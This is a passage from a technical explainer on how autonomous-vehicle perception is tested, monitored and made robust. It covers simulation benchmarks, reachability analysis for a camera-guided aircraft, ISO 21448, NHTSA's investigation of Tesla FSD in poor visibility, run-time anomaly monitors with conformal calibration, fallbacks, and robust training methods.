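Game-like graphics may lack the clutter that confuses a camera network, so several groups now build simulations from real drives. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on the recording of a street until it can render the street from positions where the camera never was. The researchers then place a vehicle in the car's path, either stationary, oncoming or crossing from the side, and let a driving model respond. The name comes from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. A run without a collision scores 5, and a run with one scores

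4 × (1 − impact speed / speed of the impact if the car had done nothing)

with a minimum of zero. A car that halves the impact speed thus gets 2 points, and one that takes no effective action gets none.

UniAD and VAD, two well-known end-to-end models that had done well on recorded drives, collided in roughly nine out of ten runs. Collisions fell substantially when the researchers added a step that shifted each planned path away from the objects the model itself had reported. The models must therefore often have detected the obstacle and planned a path through it anyway, a fault that would not show up in a perception score.

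Simulating every step is slow, so *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) renders a set of views beforehand, from positions near the one the car is likely to reach, and tests the planner once from each. It gives more weight to views near where the planner's path would have led. The test therefore covers recovery from small errors, which recordings of good drivers lack. The results explained about 80 percent of the variation in the same planners' closed-loop scores, compared with 70 percent for the best earlier test on recordings.

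Re-rendering is limited to streets that somebody has recorded. A learned world model, a network trained to generate the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions, can also produce scenes nobody has driven through. In February 2026 Waymo presented one built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It generates camera and lidar data and can add a tornado or an elephant to the road. World models are probably the most promising tool for testing the many strange situations that developers cannot stage.

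A purely generated video may not include the true position of every object, which a conventional simulator stores. If a car brakes beneath a generated bridge, the tester has to work out from the images whether the deck was high enough, which is the same judgment the car is being tested on. The world model that generates the video also learned from recordings, so in rare scenes it may predict how water or a falling load behaves no better than the car does.

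### Whether a simulated failure is real

A simulated crash can come from a fault in the controller or from a simulator error, such as an unrealistic image, wrong tyre grip or a pedestrian who moves unnaturally. The most direct check is to stage the scenario on a test track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont et al., 2020) describes such tests with a real self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy. About 62 percent of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and about 93 percent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Both percentages are rough because there were few track runs.

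For networks that take camera images, engineers can do an easier check by rendering the exact view that a real camera recorded and comparing the network's output on the two images. If a detector finds a truck in 96 percent of real frames and 95 percent of rendered ones, the rendering probably isn't causing the failures. If it finds the truck in only 70 percent of rendered frames, the simulated crashes may be due to the rendering. The comparison is possible only along the recorded route, but a failing car leaves that route, and re-rendered images usually get worse further away from it.

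Engineers can also edit the suspected cause out of the image and run the scenario again. If the car now behaves correctly, they can look for that object or pattern in real recordings. Researchers confirmed one of the taxiing aircraft's failures this way.

### The taxiing aircraft: a map of every failure

Instead of searching for individual failures, Chakraborty and Bansal calculate every starting state from which the simulated Cessna will leave the runway. They call this set the backward reachable tube. In symbols, with O for the unsafe states and x(s) for the aircraft's state at time s if it starts at x and follows its vision-based controller:

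tube = { x : x(s) is in O for some time s between now and the horizon T }

To compute the tube, they first give each state a safety margin. The aircraft is unsafe at 10 metres from the centreline, so if its offset is d, the margin is

l(x) = 10 − |d|

which is positive on the runway and zero or negative off it. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the aircraft will have at any time before T. A state belongs to the tube exactly when V(x) ≤ 0. In the earlier example, an aircraft that started 9 metres to the right with its nose 15 degrees outward turned back at about 9.9 metres when its readings were correct. Its value is therefore about 0.1, just outside the tube. With a constant reading error of 4 metres, the same state is inside.

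The value can be worked out backwards from the end. At the horizon it equals the margin. One time step earlier, it is either the present margin or the value of the state that comes next, whichever is smaller:

V(x, T) = l(x)

V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) )

Here x′ is where the aircraft will be a moment later, which depends on how it steers, and so on what the network makes of the image at x. (The researchers solve the continuous-time version of this rule, a partial differential equation known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman variational inequality.)

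The calculation needs the steering command only at the points of a grid, so a simulator can supply the images. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the state space into a grid. The three dimensions are the offset from −11 to 11 metres, the position along the runway from 100 to 250 metres, and the heading from −28 to 28 degrees. With 101 values each, there are about 1.03 million points.
2. At every point, have the flight simulator X-Plane render the view from the wing, pass it through the network and record the steering command.
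3. Work backwards from the horizon to get the value at each point, and collect the points where it is zero or less.
4. Inspect the images at those points and along the paths that start there.

They also compute the tube for an aircraft whose network always reads its position and heading correctly. Some states lead to failure even then, such as one at the edge with the nose pointing outward. If a state is in the real tube but not in this ideal one, vision errors cause the failure.

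Most of those failures lay near the runway's edges, where the network's estimates were poor. The ideal tube was symmetrical, but the real one was larger for starts to the right of the centreline, because the camera sits on the right wing and captures less of the runway from there. An engineer could therefore try a different camera position before collecting more training data.

At 110 metres along the runway, the tube bulged on the right-hand side. The suspected cause was the side marking that the network mistook for the centreline by day. Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the image with a patch of runway colour, and the aircraft completed its run. They then took the night-time view, in which the marking is almost invisible, and blended the daytime marking back in at various strengths. The error in the estimated offset shrank as the marking dimmed. Together, the two edits are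 strong evidence that the marking caused the failure, at least in the simulator. The network had been trained on images from the same simulator, X-Plane, so unfamiliar graphics can't explain the failure. However, neither experiment shows how a real aircraft at that airport would behave.

The same method revealed different errors in a small wheeled robot that uses a camera to navigate offices. Its five-dimensional state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. For this robot, the researchers computed the states from which it reaches its goal without a collision, and treated all others as failures. The robot clipped table corners and chair legs because it turned too little when close to them. It also drove into one wall, but the network planned a sensible path when the researchers recoloured that wall to match another. At a glass door with a low wooden base, the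 robot headed for the floor visible behind the glass.

The aircraft analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. The paper estimates that running a separate simulation from every grid point, at six seconds each, would take 67.5 days. That estimate implies a grid of about a million points, but the paper mentions only about 100,000, which would take about a week. Either way, the analysis is much faster because it renders the image for each state once and reuses it for every path through that state.

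Random simulation is a reasonable way to find a single example of a failure. It took an average of 145 runs, or about 15 minutes, to hit the failure at the side marking. But somebody would have to notice that this failure differed from the others, and the runs would not show how far it extended, whereas the bulge in the tube showed both the difference and the extent.

The method's main limitation is the number of dimensions it can handle. The robot's grid had 24 million points and took about 6.5 days to compute. With 21 values per added dimension, a sixth dimension would increase that to more than four months, and a seventh to almost eight years. Including the position, heading and speed of one other moving car would increase it to over 3,000 years. The researchers suggest replacing the grid with samples and a neural network, which scales better but provides less assurance.

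Memory also adds dimensions. The calculation assumes that the present state determines the image and the image determines the action. A car that tracks pedestrians also acts on stored positions, labels and speeds, which would all have to be added to the state, so the method in this form could not have represented the Tempe failure. Each tube also applies to only one environment, so a different runway, time of day or layer of snow requires a new one. The method can miss a marking that matters only between two grid points. The failures it does find can be used for training, for example to train a run-time monitor.

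### What ISO 21448 asks of developers

None of these methods shows when a developer has tested enough. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, offers a framework for that decision. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as a camera and network mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. Electrical failures in the camera come under another standard, ISO 26262.

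The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The examples in the table are not from the standard.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The car passes under a bridge it has met in testing | The car would cope with a scene nobody has thought of |
| **Hazardous** | The car brakes for the bridge's shadow when the sun is low | The car will follow a row of cones into a closed lane, and nobody has tried it |

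The standard calls for developers to identify what could go wrong and what could trigger it, such as low sun combined with a particular road angle. They then reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it operates, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from areas at risk of flooding. They can test requirements directly against the known scenarios. To find unknown ones, they must search more broadly, through varied driving, simulation and analysis, until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to keep watching for new hazards after release.

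The developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable. The standard requires a criterion and a justification for it, but it doesn't set one rate of harm for every system. The simplest mileage test takes 275 million miles if a company aims to match the human death rate, and 2.75 billion if it aims for a tenth of that rate. The standard also leaves the developer to argue that a simulator is realistic enough and that the list of triggers is reasonably complete.

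The Good–Turing estimate can help a team roughly judge how complete its search for unusual situations is. It puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a fleet records 10,000 odd situations in 10 million miles, and 40 of them are the only one of their kind, the next odd situation has about a 0.4 percent chance of being a new kind. That works out to about one new kind every 250,000 miles. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new situation will be, and it depends on what the team counts as a kind. If the team groups a stop sign on a billboard with one on a T-shirt, fewer situations are unique and the search looks closer to complete, even though the car may handle only one of them correctly.

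## Noticing at run time that perception cannot be trusted

Testing never finds every failure, so a car also needs a run-time monitor, which detects when perception has become unreliable during driving. When the monitor raises an alarm, the car can switch to a fallback, a safer behaviour such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has a monitor for poor visibility, but US regulators suspect that it often fails to warn drivers in time.

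### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla introduced this monitor, which it calls a degradation detection system, when it began to drop radar in 2021. It is supposed to recognise when something impairs the cameras' view and alert the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. In one, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian.

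NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So both perception and the monitor had failed, probably for the same reason, since both depend on the cameras.

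The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the federal crash-reporting rule on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Those crashes might still have happened, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts to it.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the evaluation. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the agency's concern to the updated monitor and adds six recent incidents. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that such an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem, but the upgrade is not a finding that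 a defect exists.

The two documents give different vehicle counts because they cover different model years. The preliminary evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles up to model year 2024, and the engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 up to model year 2026.

The monitor's failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes, because the documents don't include how many times it warned drivers correctly. There may also have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

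Tesla says publicly that cameras are enough. On an April 2025 earnings call, it claimed that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk making the same argument as Karpathy, that people also drive by sight. Tesla's detailed answers to NHTSA are mostly hidden. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

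NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, gave Tesla until 12 August to supply more information. The agency asked how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover. It also requested the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and asked whether changes that reduced false braking led to more misses. It asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

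The letter also lists public statements for Tesla to defend or correct. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as under way. In November, Tesla promised improved speed handling in bad weather in its release notes for version 15, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). This change could make fog less dangerous, but it doesn't show whether drivers now get earlier warnings.

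### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar input

The cheapest monitor uses the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each label a raw score z and converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(label) = e^z(label) / (sum of e^z over all labels)

The monitor raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a threshold, such as 80 percent. If the network gives "bridge" a score of 6, "truck" 2 and "sign" 1, the probability of "bridge" is 97.6 percent and the monitor raises no alarm.

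A network can be just as confident about something unlike anything in its training data. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, and the labels usually don't include "none of these", so the known labels share all of it. Confidence can even rise as the input gets stranger. If an odd image contains the features of a bridge at twice their usual strength, the scores might double to 12, 4 and 2, which gives "bridge" 99.96 percent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a common family of networks behaves this way in almost every direction away from the training data.

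Another approach is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and compare their answers. The networks should agree on familiar images, because the training data determined the answer, but their answers should differ on unfamiliar images, where each network extrapolates differently. The monitor measures how much the answers differ and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

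However, networks trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut. Suppose an aircraft is on the centreline and five networks place it 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 metres to the left. The standard deviation is only 0.14 metres, so the monitor would accept an estimate that is wrong by 4 metres.

A monitor can also measure how far a new image is from the training data. Comparing pixels would be of little use, because moving the camera slightly changes most of them. The monitor instead compares features, the values that an inner layer of the network computes from the image. Engineers first pass the training images through the network and record the mean m and typical spread s of each feature f. In a simple version, the distance of a new image is

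distance = √( ((f₁ − m₁) / s₁)² + ((f₂ − m₂) / s₂)² + … )

and the monitor raises an alarm if this exceeds the distance of, say, 99 percent of ordinary images that the engineers had set aside. The weakness is that training keeps only the features that help with the labels. If a network tells bridges from trailers by the walls beside the road, its features may contain little else, and an unfamiliar vehicle between ordinary walls can appear normal.

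Reconstruction error requires a separate network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on ordinary driving, so it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. The monitor compares the two images:

error = average over all pixels of (original − rebuilt)²

This error also depends on how much detail the image contains. Dense fog is an almost uniform grey, so the autoencoder may rebuild it more accurately than a clear view of a leafy street. Such a monitor could miss the conditions it is meant to detect.

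Tesla has not published how its monitor works. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the sizes of the monitor's training datasets, its classification threshold and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust, which suggests that the monitor is a classifier trained on labelled examples of poor visibility. Such a classifier may recognise the conditions in its training data well, but it offers no particular protection against conditions outside that data.

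### What conformal calibration guarantees

Each of these methods produces a number, and engineers have to decide where to set the threshold for an alarm. Conformal calibration sets it so that the monitor misses no more than a chosen share of failures. If a higher score means a higher risk of failure, and the engineers want to catch 99 percent of failures, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect 999 images that led to failure and that played no part in training the monitor.
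2. Score them all and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Set the threshold at the 990th score.
4. Raise an alarm for every new image that scores at least that high.

If a new failing image comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The monitor raises an alarm if the image ranks in the top 990, so it catches the image with a probability of at least 99 percent. This holds for any score, but a useless one requires a threshold so low that nearly every safe image triggers an alarm too.

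This argument depends on exchangeability, which means roughly that the new image and the calibration images are equally likely to have come in any order. A new city or a kind of fog missing from the calibration set breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies in the situations where a monitor is most needed.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all conditions. If 5 percent of failures happen in fog, a monitor that catches 80 percent of those and all the others still catches 99 percent overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog if they have enough recorded failures in fog.

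### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that is right about nearly every image can still be wrong in nearly every alarm, because real failures are so rare. Suppose 1 decision in 100,000 is truly unsafe, and the monitor catches 99 percent of unsafe decisions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of safe ones. In 10 million decisions the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
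| Unsafe | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms, or about 1 in 100, are correct. If the car makes ten decisions a second, a false alarm comes about every 100 seconds on average, and a genuine one less than once every two and a half hours. A driver who heard a chime that often would soon learn to ignore it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to make their alerts less intrusive, though Tesla's reasons for removing the chime are not public.

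For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000 decisions. Engineers could require alarms on several images in a row before the system acts, but this delays the response.

They can also choose a milder response. If 1 alarm in 100 is correct, responding is worthwhile only if preventing one failure outweighs the harm of about 100 unnecessary responses. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but a hard stop on a busy freeway almost certainly would not.

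### Monitoring the whole loop

The four detectors measure how strange an image is or how uncertain the network is, but a car can safely drive past a strange sight such as a hot-air balloon. A system-level monitor instead flags an input if it is likely to lead to failure of the whole closed loop. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built one for the simulated taxiing aircraft, using the same kind of map that had revealed its failures:

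1. For three runways, at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., under clear and overcast skies, they computed the set of states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds.
2. In each of these 12 conditions, they picked 20,000 random states and rendered the camera's view, for a total of 240,000 images.
3. They labelled an image a failure if its state belonged to the failing set and safe otherwise. This took no manual work.
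4. They trained an image classifier to predict the label from the image alone.

They then tested the monitor at 5 p.m., a time of day missing from its training data, on the same runways and on two new ones. It caught 90 to 97 percent of failing images, depending on the runway and sky conditions. It flagged views near the runway's edge and views of the markings that the controller mistakes for the centreline, though nobody had labelled those markings. At one position it correctly flagged the daytime view but not the night view, because at night the runway lights helped the controller estimate its position.

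For comparison, Gupta and colleagues labelled an image a failure whenever the controller's estimate of the aircraft's position was too far off. This method wrongly flagged some states where the estimate was poor but the aircraft recovered, and it missed others where a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the permitted error did not solve the problem.

An ensemble of five networks also did poorly. In one region all five agreed on wrong estimates, so a monitor based on disagreement missed those failures. The networks also disagreed near the middle of the range of states, where the aircraft was safe. Chakraborty and colleagues later tested SCOD, a method that checks whether the network's output for an input is sensitive to different weight changes than its outputs on the training data. It looked more promising than the other two but still missed many failures on one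 side of the runway.

These comparisons favour the system-level monitor, but they don't show by how much. The researchers compare the methods mainly on maps of starting states and don't report the ensemble's recall (the share of failures it catches) alongside their monitor's. Their monitor also had the advantage of training on known failures of this controller. If the controller changed, the failing states would have to be computed again.

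### What a high catch rate costs

Chakraborty and colleagues also applied conformal calibration to an improved version of the monitor, with a target of 99.5 percent recall. The resulting rule flags any image to which the classifier assigns even a 1.9 percent chance of failure. The table shows recall and overall accuracy on clear evenings with three thresholds: the usual 50 percent, the calibrated one, and one recalibrated with images from the test conditions.

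| Runway | 50% threshold: recall / accuracy | Calibrated: recall / accuracy | Recalibrated: recall / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 98.8 / 95.3 | 99.5 / 90.5 | 99.7 / 87.3 |
| Atlanta | 99.4 / 97.5 | 99.9 / 94.3 | 99.9 / 92.4 |
| Eielson | 98.1 / 99.1 | 99.2 / 98.8 | 99.5 / 98.5 |
| Newark (new) | 95.3 / 94.9 | 98.1 / 89.0 | 98.7 / 84.8 |
| San Francisco (new) | 99.4 / 84.8 | 99.9 / 72.3 | 99.9 / 67.0 |

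The calibrated monitor fell short of its recall target in five of ten conditions, including overcast skies. The researchers had expected this because none of the calibration images were taken in the evening or at the two new runways. Recalibration raised average recall to the target, but it requires images from the new location with known outcomes, which an aircraft arriving there for the first time would not have.

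In San Francisco, the recalibrated monitor caught almost every failure but misclassified a third of all images, and nearly all of those errors were false alarms. In use, a larger share of its alarms would probably be false, because the test used randomly chosen states, including many near the edge, while a real aircraft spends most of its time near the centreline, where failures are rare.

The monitor is limited by its own training data. Yellow lines on one test runway misled the controller, and the monitor missed many of the resulting failures because none of its training runways had such lines. It also had trouble near the border of the failing set, where two almost identical images can lead to different outcomes.

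### Slowing the aircraft down

The simplest fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image and restores full control to the normal controller as soon as an image is not flagged. Gupta and colleagues report that on one runway this reduced the share of failing states from 25.75 to 18.24 percent. With the later monitor, Chakraborty and colleagues reduced it to 14.83 percent, which is 42 percent below the original share. More than half of the failing states remained, though some of these may be states from which no controller could succeed.

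The fallback also slows the aircraft only gradually. The system processes 25 images a second, so an aircraft that starts at 5 metres per second needs 20 seconds of uninterrupted alarms, and 50 metres of runway, to stop. The 2023 analysis covered only eight seconds, after which the aircraft would still be moving at 3 metres per second, so some of the failures counted as prevented may only have been delayed. Slowing down does give the aircraft a better chance of avoiding failure, because the steering law sets the rate of turn, and a slower aircraft turning at the same rate follows a tighter curve.

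Another fallback replaced the camera's estimate with a simulated GPS reading that was typically off by a metre in position and a degree in heading. It also shrank the failing set considerably. This approach requires a second source that doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. A car with only cameras has no such source in fog.

### Asking a language model whether a scene is odd

A monitor trained on a controller's known failures is unlikely to recognise a truck that carries traffic lights if nobody simulated one. Language models are trained on text about trucks, cargo and traffic lights, so they might identify the problem without an example. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues tested this in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, the 2023 study that recreated the truck and the billboard in a simulator. An object detector turns the image into short descriptions, such as "traffic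 light on a truck". The language model then assesses whether each described object is normal and whether it could make the car behave unsafely.

Its judgments largely agreed with people's, but it can only judge what the detector has described. If the description says "traffic light" and omits the truck, it contains nothing unusual to detect. A model may also classify an odd scene as normal, as GPT-4o did with the stop sign on a billboard. A monitor that reads text in the scene may be vulnerable to the same written commands as the controller.

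Generating a written answer can take seconds. At 65 mph a car covers 58 metres in two seconds, so it can't wait for an answer before every decision. The same group's 2024 paper, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, splits the work into a fast check and a slow one. For the fast check, a small language model converts the description of the scene into a list of numbers, and the monitor compares this list with stored ones from ordinary operation. If none is similar enough, a larger model reasons about the scene and chooses a fallback.

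While the larger model is working, the planner keeps the vehicle where every candidate fallback is still possible. For example, suppose the odd object is 150 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 65 mph and needs 60 metres to stop. The car can continue at that speed for 90 metres, or 3.1 seconds, and still stop in time. If the model might take four seconds to respond, the car has to start slowing down immediately.

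Even with a fairly small model, the fast check was more accurate than GPT models that reasoned about the scene in writing. But it again measures unfamiliarity, so an ordinary scene that the controller misreads will pass, and the larger model will never examine it.

### Failure detectors for robot arms

A monitor can also read a vision-language-action model's internal values while the model runs. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that these values differ between successful and failed attempts, and that the difference is similar across tasks. They trained a small network to turn the values into a failure score, which it updates throughout the attempt, and set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration. The detector also worked on tasks outside its training data, in simulation and on real robots.

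SAFE needs recordings of failures, but the monitor in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns only from successful attempts. It raises an alarm when an attempt differs too much from them. The alarm threshold changes over the course of the task, because an empty hand is normal at the start but may signal failure near the end. Training only on successes makes data easier to collect, but the monitor can also raise an alarm during an unusual attempt that would have succeeded.

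A robot arm at a table can usually pause without harm, and dropping a cup does little damage, so the arm's detector can be late or wrong fairly often without serious consequences. A good score in this setting is weak evidence that the same method would work on a car.

### When the fallback is dangerous too

A car that stops on a freeway becomes an obstacle, as the two Teslas did in the fatal crashes in Arizona and Florida. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. Whatever the cause, a monitor that responded to every alarm by stopping the car in its lane would repeatedly create the same hazard.

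Pulling over to the shoulder is safer if it works, but the car has to find the shoulder, check that it is empty and cross a lane of traffic using the same perception that triggered the alarm. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian during such a maneuver because it had misjudged where she was. Braking gently in the lane relies least on perception, but the car could be hit from behind. A developer therefore has to choose a fallback for each kind of failure. If one side camera is dirty, the car may still be able to pull over, but if fog obscures the view from every camera, it may have to slow down in its lane with the hazard lights on.

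Handing control to a person takes time. Suppose a stationary vehicle emerges from the fog at distance D, the car is travelling at speed v, and t seconds pass before the brakes take effect. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in time if

v × t + v² / 14 ≤ D

The table gives the highest speed that satisfies this on a dry road.

| Delay before braking | Visible for 60 m | Visible for 120 m |
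|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds (automatic braking) | 57 mph | 84 mph |
| 1.5 seconds (attentive driver) | 45 mph | 71 mph |
| 4 seconds (driver has to look up and take over) | 28 mph | 48 mph |

The delays are assumptions, but they show why a last-moment alert is nearly worthless. If the warning comes only when the obstacle appears, an inattentive driver in thick fog is safe only at city speeds. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, and the car should slow down before anybody knows whether there is an obstacle ahead.

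NHTSA's letter suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they had to intervene. A driver who is looking elsewhere will not notice a yellow symbol without a chime. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, which investigators had not confirmed. If that is true, even a loud warning might have come too late.

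A camera that watches the driver can reduce this risk. According to Tesla's notes for version 15, its attention monitoring now works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but is less strict in the faster driving profiles. Lapses in attention are most dangerous at higher speeds because the driver has less time to take over.

Tesla has also begun to transfer control from the driver to the software. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) describes a September update that lets FSD steer, brake or accelerate during manual driving when it detects an imminent collision that emergency braking alone may not prevent. This could help a distracted driver, but it relies on the same vision software as ordinary FSD, and Tesla has not published how it will handle false positives. If the software mistook a shadow for a truck, the car could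 swerve while an attentive person was driving it correctly.

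## Making perception and control more robust

A monitor and a fallback limit the harm from a misreading, but they don't make misreadings rarer. Developers can make them rarer by changing the training data, the training method or the sensors. They can also design the controller to stay safe as long as the perception error is within a known bound.

### Finding rare cases and retraining on them

A carmaker with many customers can search their cars' recordings for situations that the network handles badly. Engineers define triggers, such as a driver overriding the brakes or radar and camera readings that conflict, and a car uploads a short recording whenever one occurs. The recording goes into the training data after staff or a slower offline network labels it.

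A large fleet encounters rare situations much more often than a small one. If a situation arises once every million miles, 500,000 cars each driving 30 miles a day will meet it about 15 times a day, while a hundred test cars each driving 200 miles a day will meet it once in 50 days. But if the situation is a hundred times rarer, even the large fleet will meet it only about once a week. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* (2021), Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argues that the benefit of more data diminishes because the remaining cases are eventually unique, and nobody can train for them.

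Triggers also miss errors that have no consequences. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to stay on the pavement, the driver has no reason to intervene and the car uploads nothing.

Retraining on known failures can cause new ones. Suppose the training data include images of a grey band too blurred to identify, and 99 in 100 of these show a bridge while one shows a trailer. A well-trained network will estimate the chance of a trailer at 1 percent. To stop the car from missing trailers, engineers might count each trailer image 100 times when they retrain the network. The odds of a trailer are then 100 to 99, so the network reports a chance of about 50 percent, and the car may brake at every blurred bridge. Dividing the odds by 100 afterwards would remove the false alarms, but the car would miss trailers again. To reduce both errors, engineers need images that show how bridges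 and trailers differ, such as images of each at the same distance and in the same light.

The team also has to keep some of the failures out of training. Otherwise it can't tell whether the network has learned to handle that kind of scene or only the images it was trained on.

### Altered images and randomized simulation

Augmentation is cheaper than collecting new recordings. Engineers copy existing training images, add fog or blur, or crop them differently, and keep the labels. As in tests with transformed images, the changes must not alter the correct answer. Mirroring a road scene breaks this rule because it reverses the correct steering angle. It also moves oncoming traffic to the other side of the road.

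*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to show familiar objects in snow, in fog or as cartoons, at gradually increasing strength. The researchers retrained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on equal parts generated and original images. Its accuracy rose from 27.34 to 37.57 percent on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, but fell from 80.15 to 78.11 percent on ordinary photographs, which means about 10 percent more errors. The gain may not extend to images very different from those in ImageNet-R, because the researchers modelled eight of their 14 kinds of change on ones found in that set.

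Engineers can also retrain a large pretrained model that many applications share. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models from OpenAI and Meta. Each turns an image into a list of numbers, which other software uses to classify objects or estimate depth. Everyday changes such as blur and compression altered these numbers considerably and made both tasks less accurate. The paper proposes retraining the model to minimize a weighted sum of two losses, one for how much the numbers change when the image is altered and one for how much less useful they become. Liu and colleagues report that this made the models more robust without making the tasks less accurate. Engineers still have to decide in advance which changes the model should ignore.

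Randomized simulation goes further and varies the colours, textures, lighting and backgrounds of rendered scenes at random, so that they no longer predict the answer. It can remove the shortcut in the earlier example, where a network told bridges from trailers by the walls beside the road. That cue was right 98 percent of the time in the home region and 30 percent in a new city, while shape was right 90 percent of the time everywhere. If the simulator places walls at random, the walls are right only half the time in simulated images. With a share p of such images in the training set, they are right in

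98 − 48p percent

of all training images. Once p exceeds one sixth, shape is the better cue. The network's errors in the new city then fall from 700 to 100 per 1,000 images, but its errors at home rise from 20 to 100.

A developer who tests only under familiar conditions would conclude that randomization had made the network worse. Randomization may also fail to remove the shortcut, because a large network can learn to recognise simulated images and rely on shape only in those images.

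### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training includes an attack in the training process. In the earlier notation for attacks, with w for the network's weights, the objective is to

minimize over w the average of [ max over allowed d of L(f_w(x + d), y) ]

For each training image, the inner step searches for the change that most increases the network's loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image. If the search takes ten iterations, each needing about as much computation as an ordinary training step, the total is roughly 11 times that of ordinary training.

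Adversarial training also often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because it discourages the network from using cues that are informative but easy to alter. Suppose shape distinguishes bridges from trucks 95 percent of the time, and no small change can affect it. Each of 10,000 pixels is also weakly informative, with an average value of +0.03 for a bridge and −0.03 for a truck, and random variation of about 1. The pixels' sum is about +300 or −300, with a typical variation of 100, so its sign identifies the object correctly 99.9 percent of the time. But an attacker can reverse the sum by shifting every pixel by 0.06, and the sign is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time. Adversarial training makes the network ignore the pixel sum and rely on shape. The network is then 95 percent accurate with or without an attack, so it makes dozens of times as many errors on ordinary images as before.

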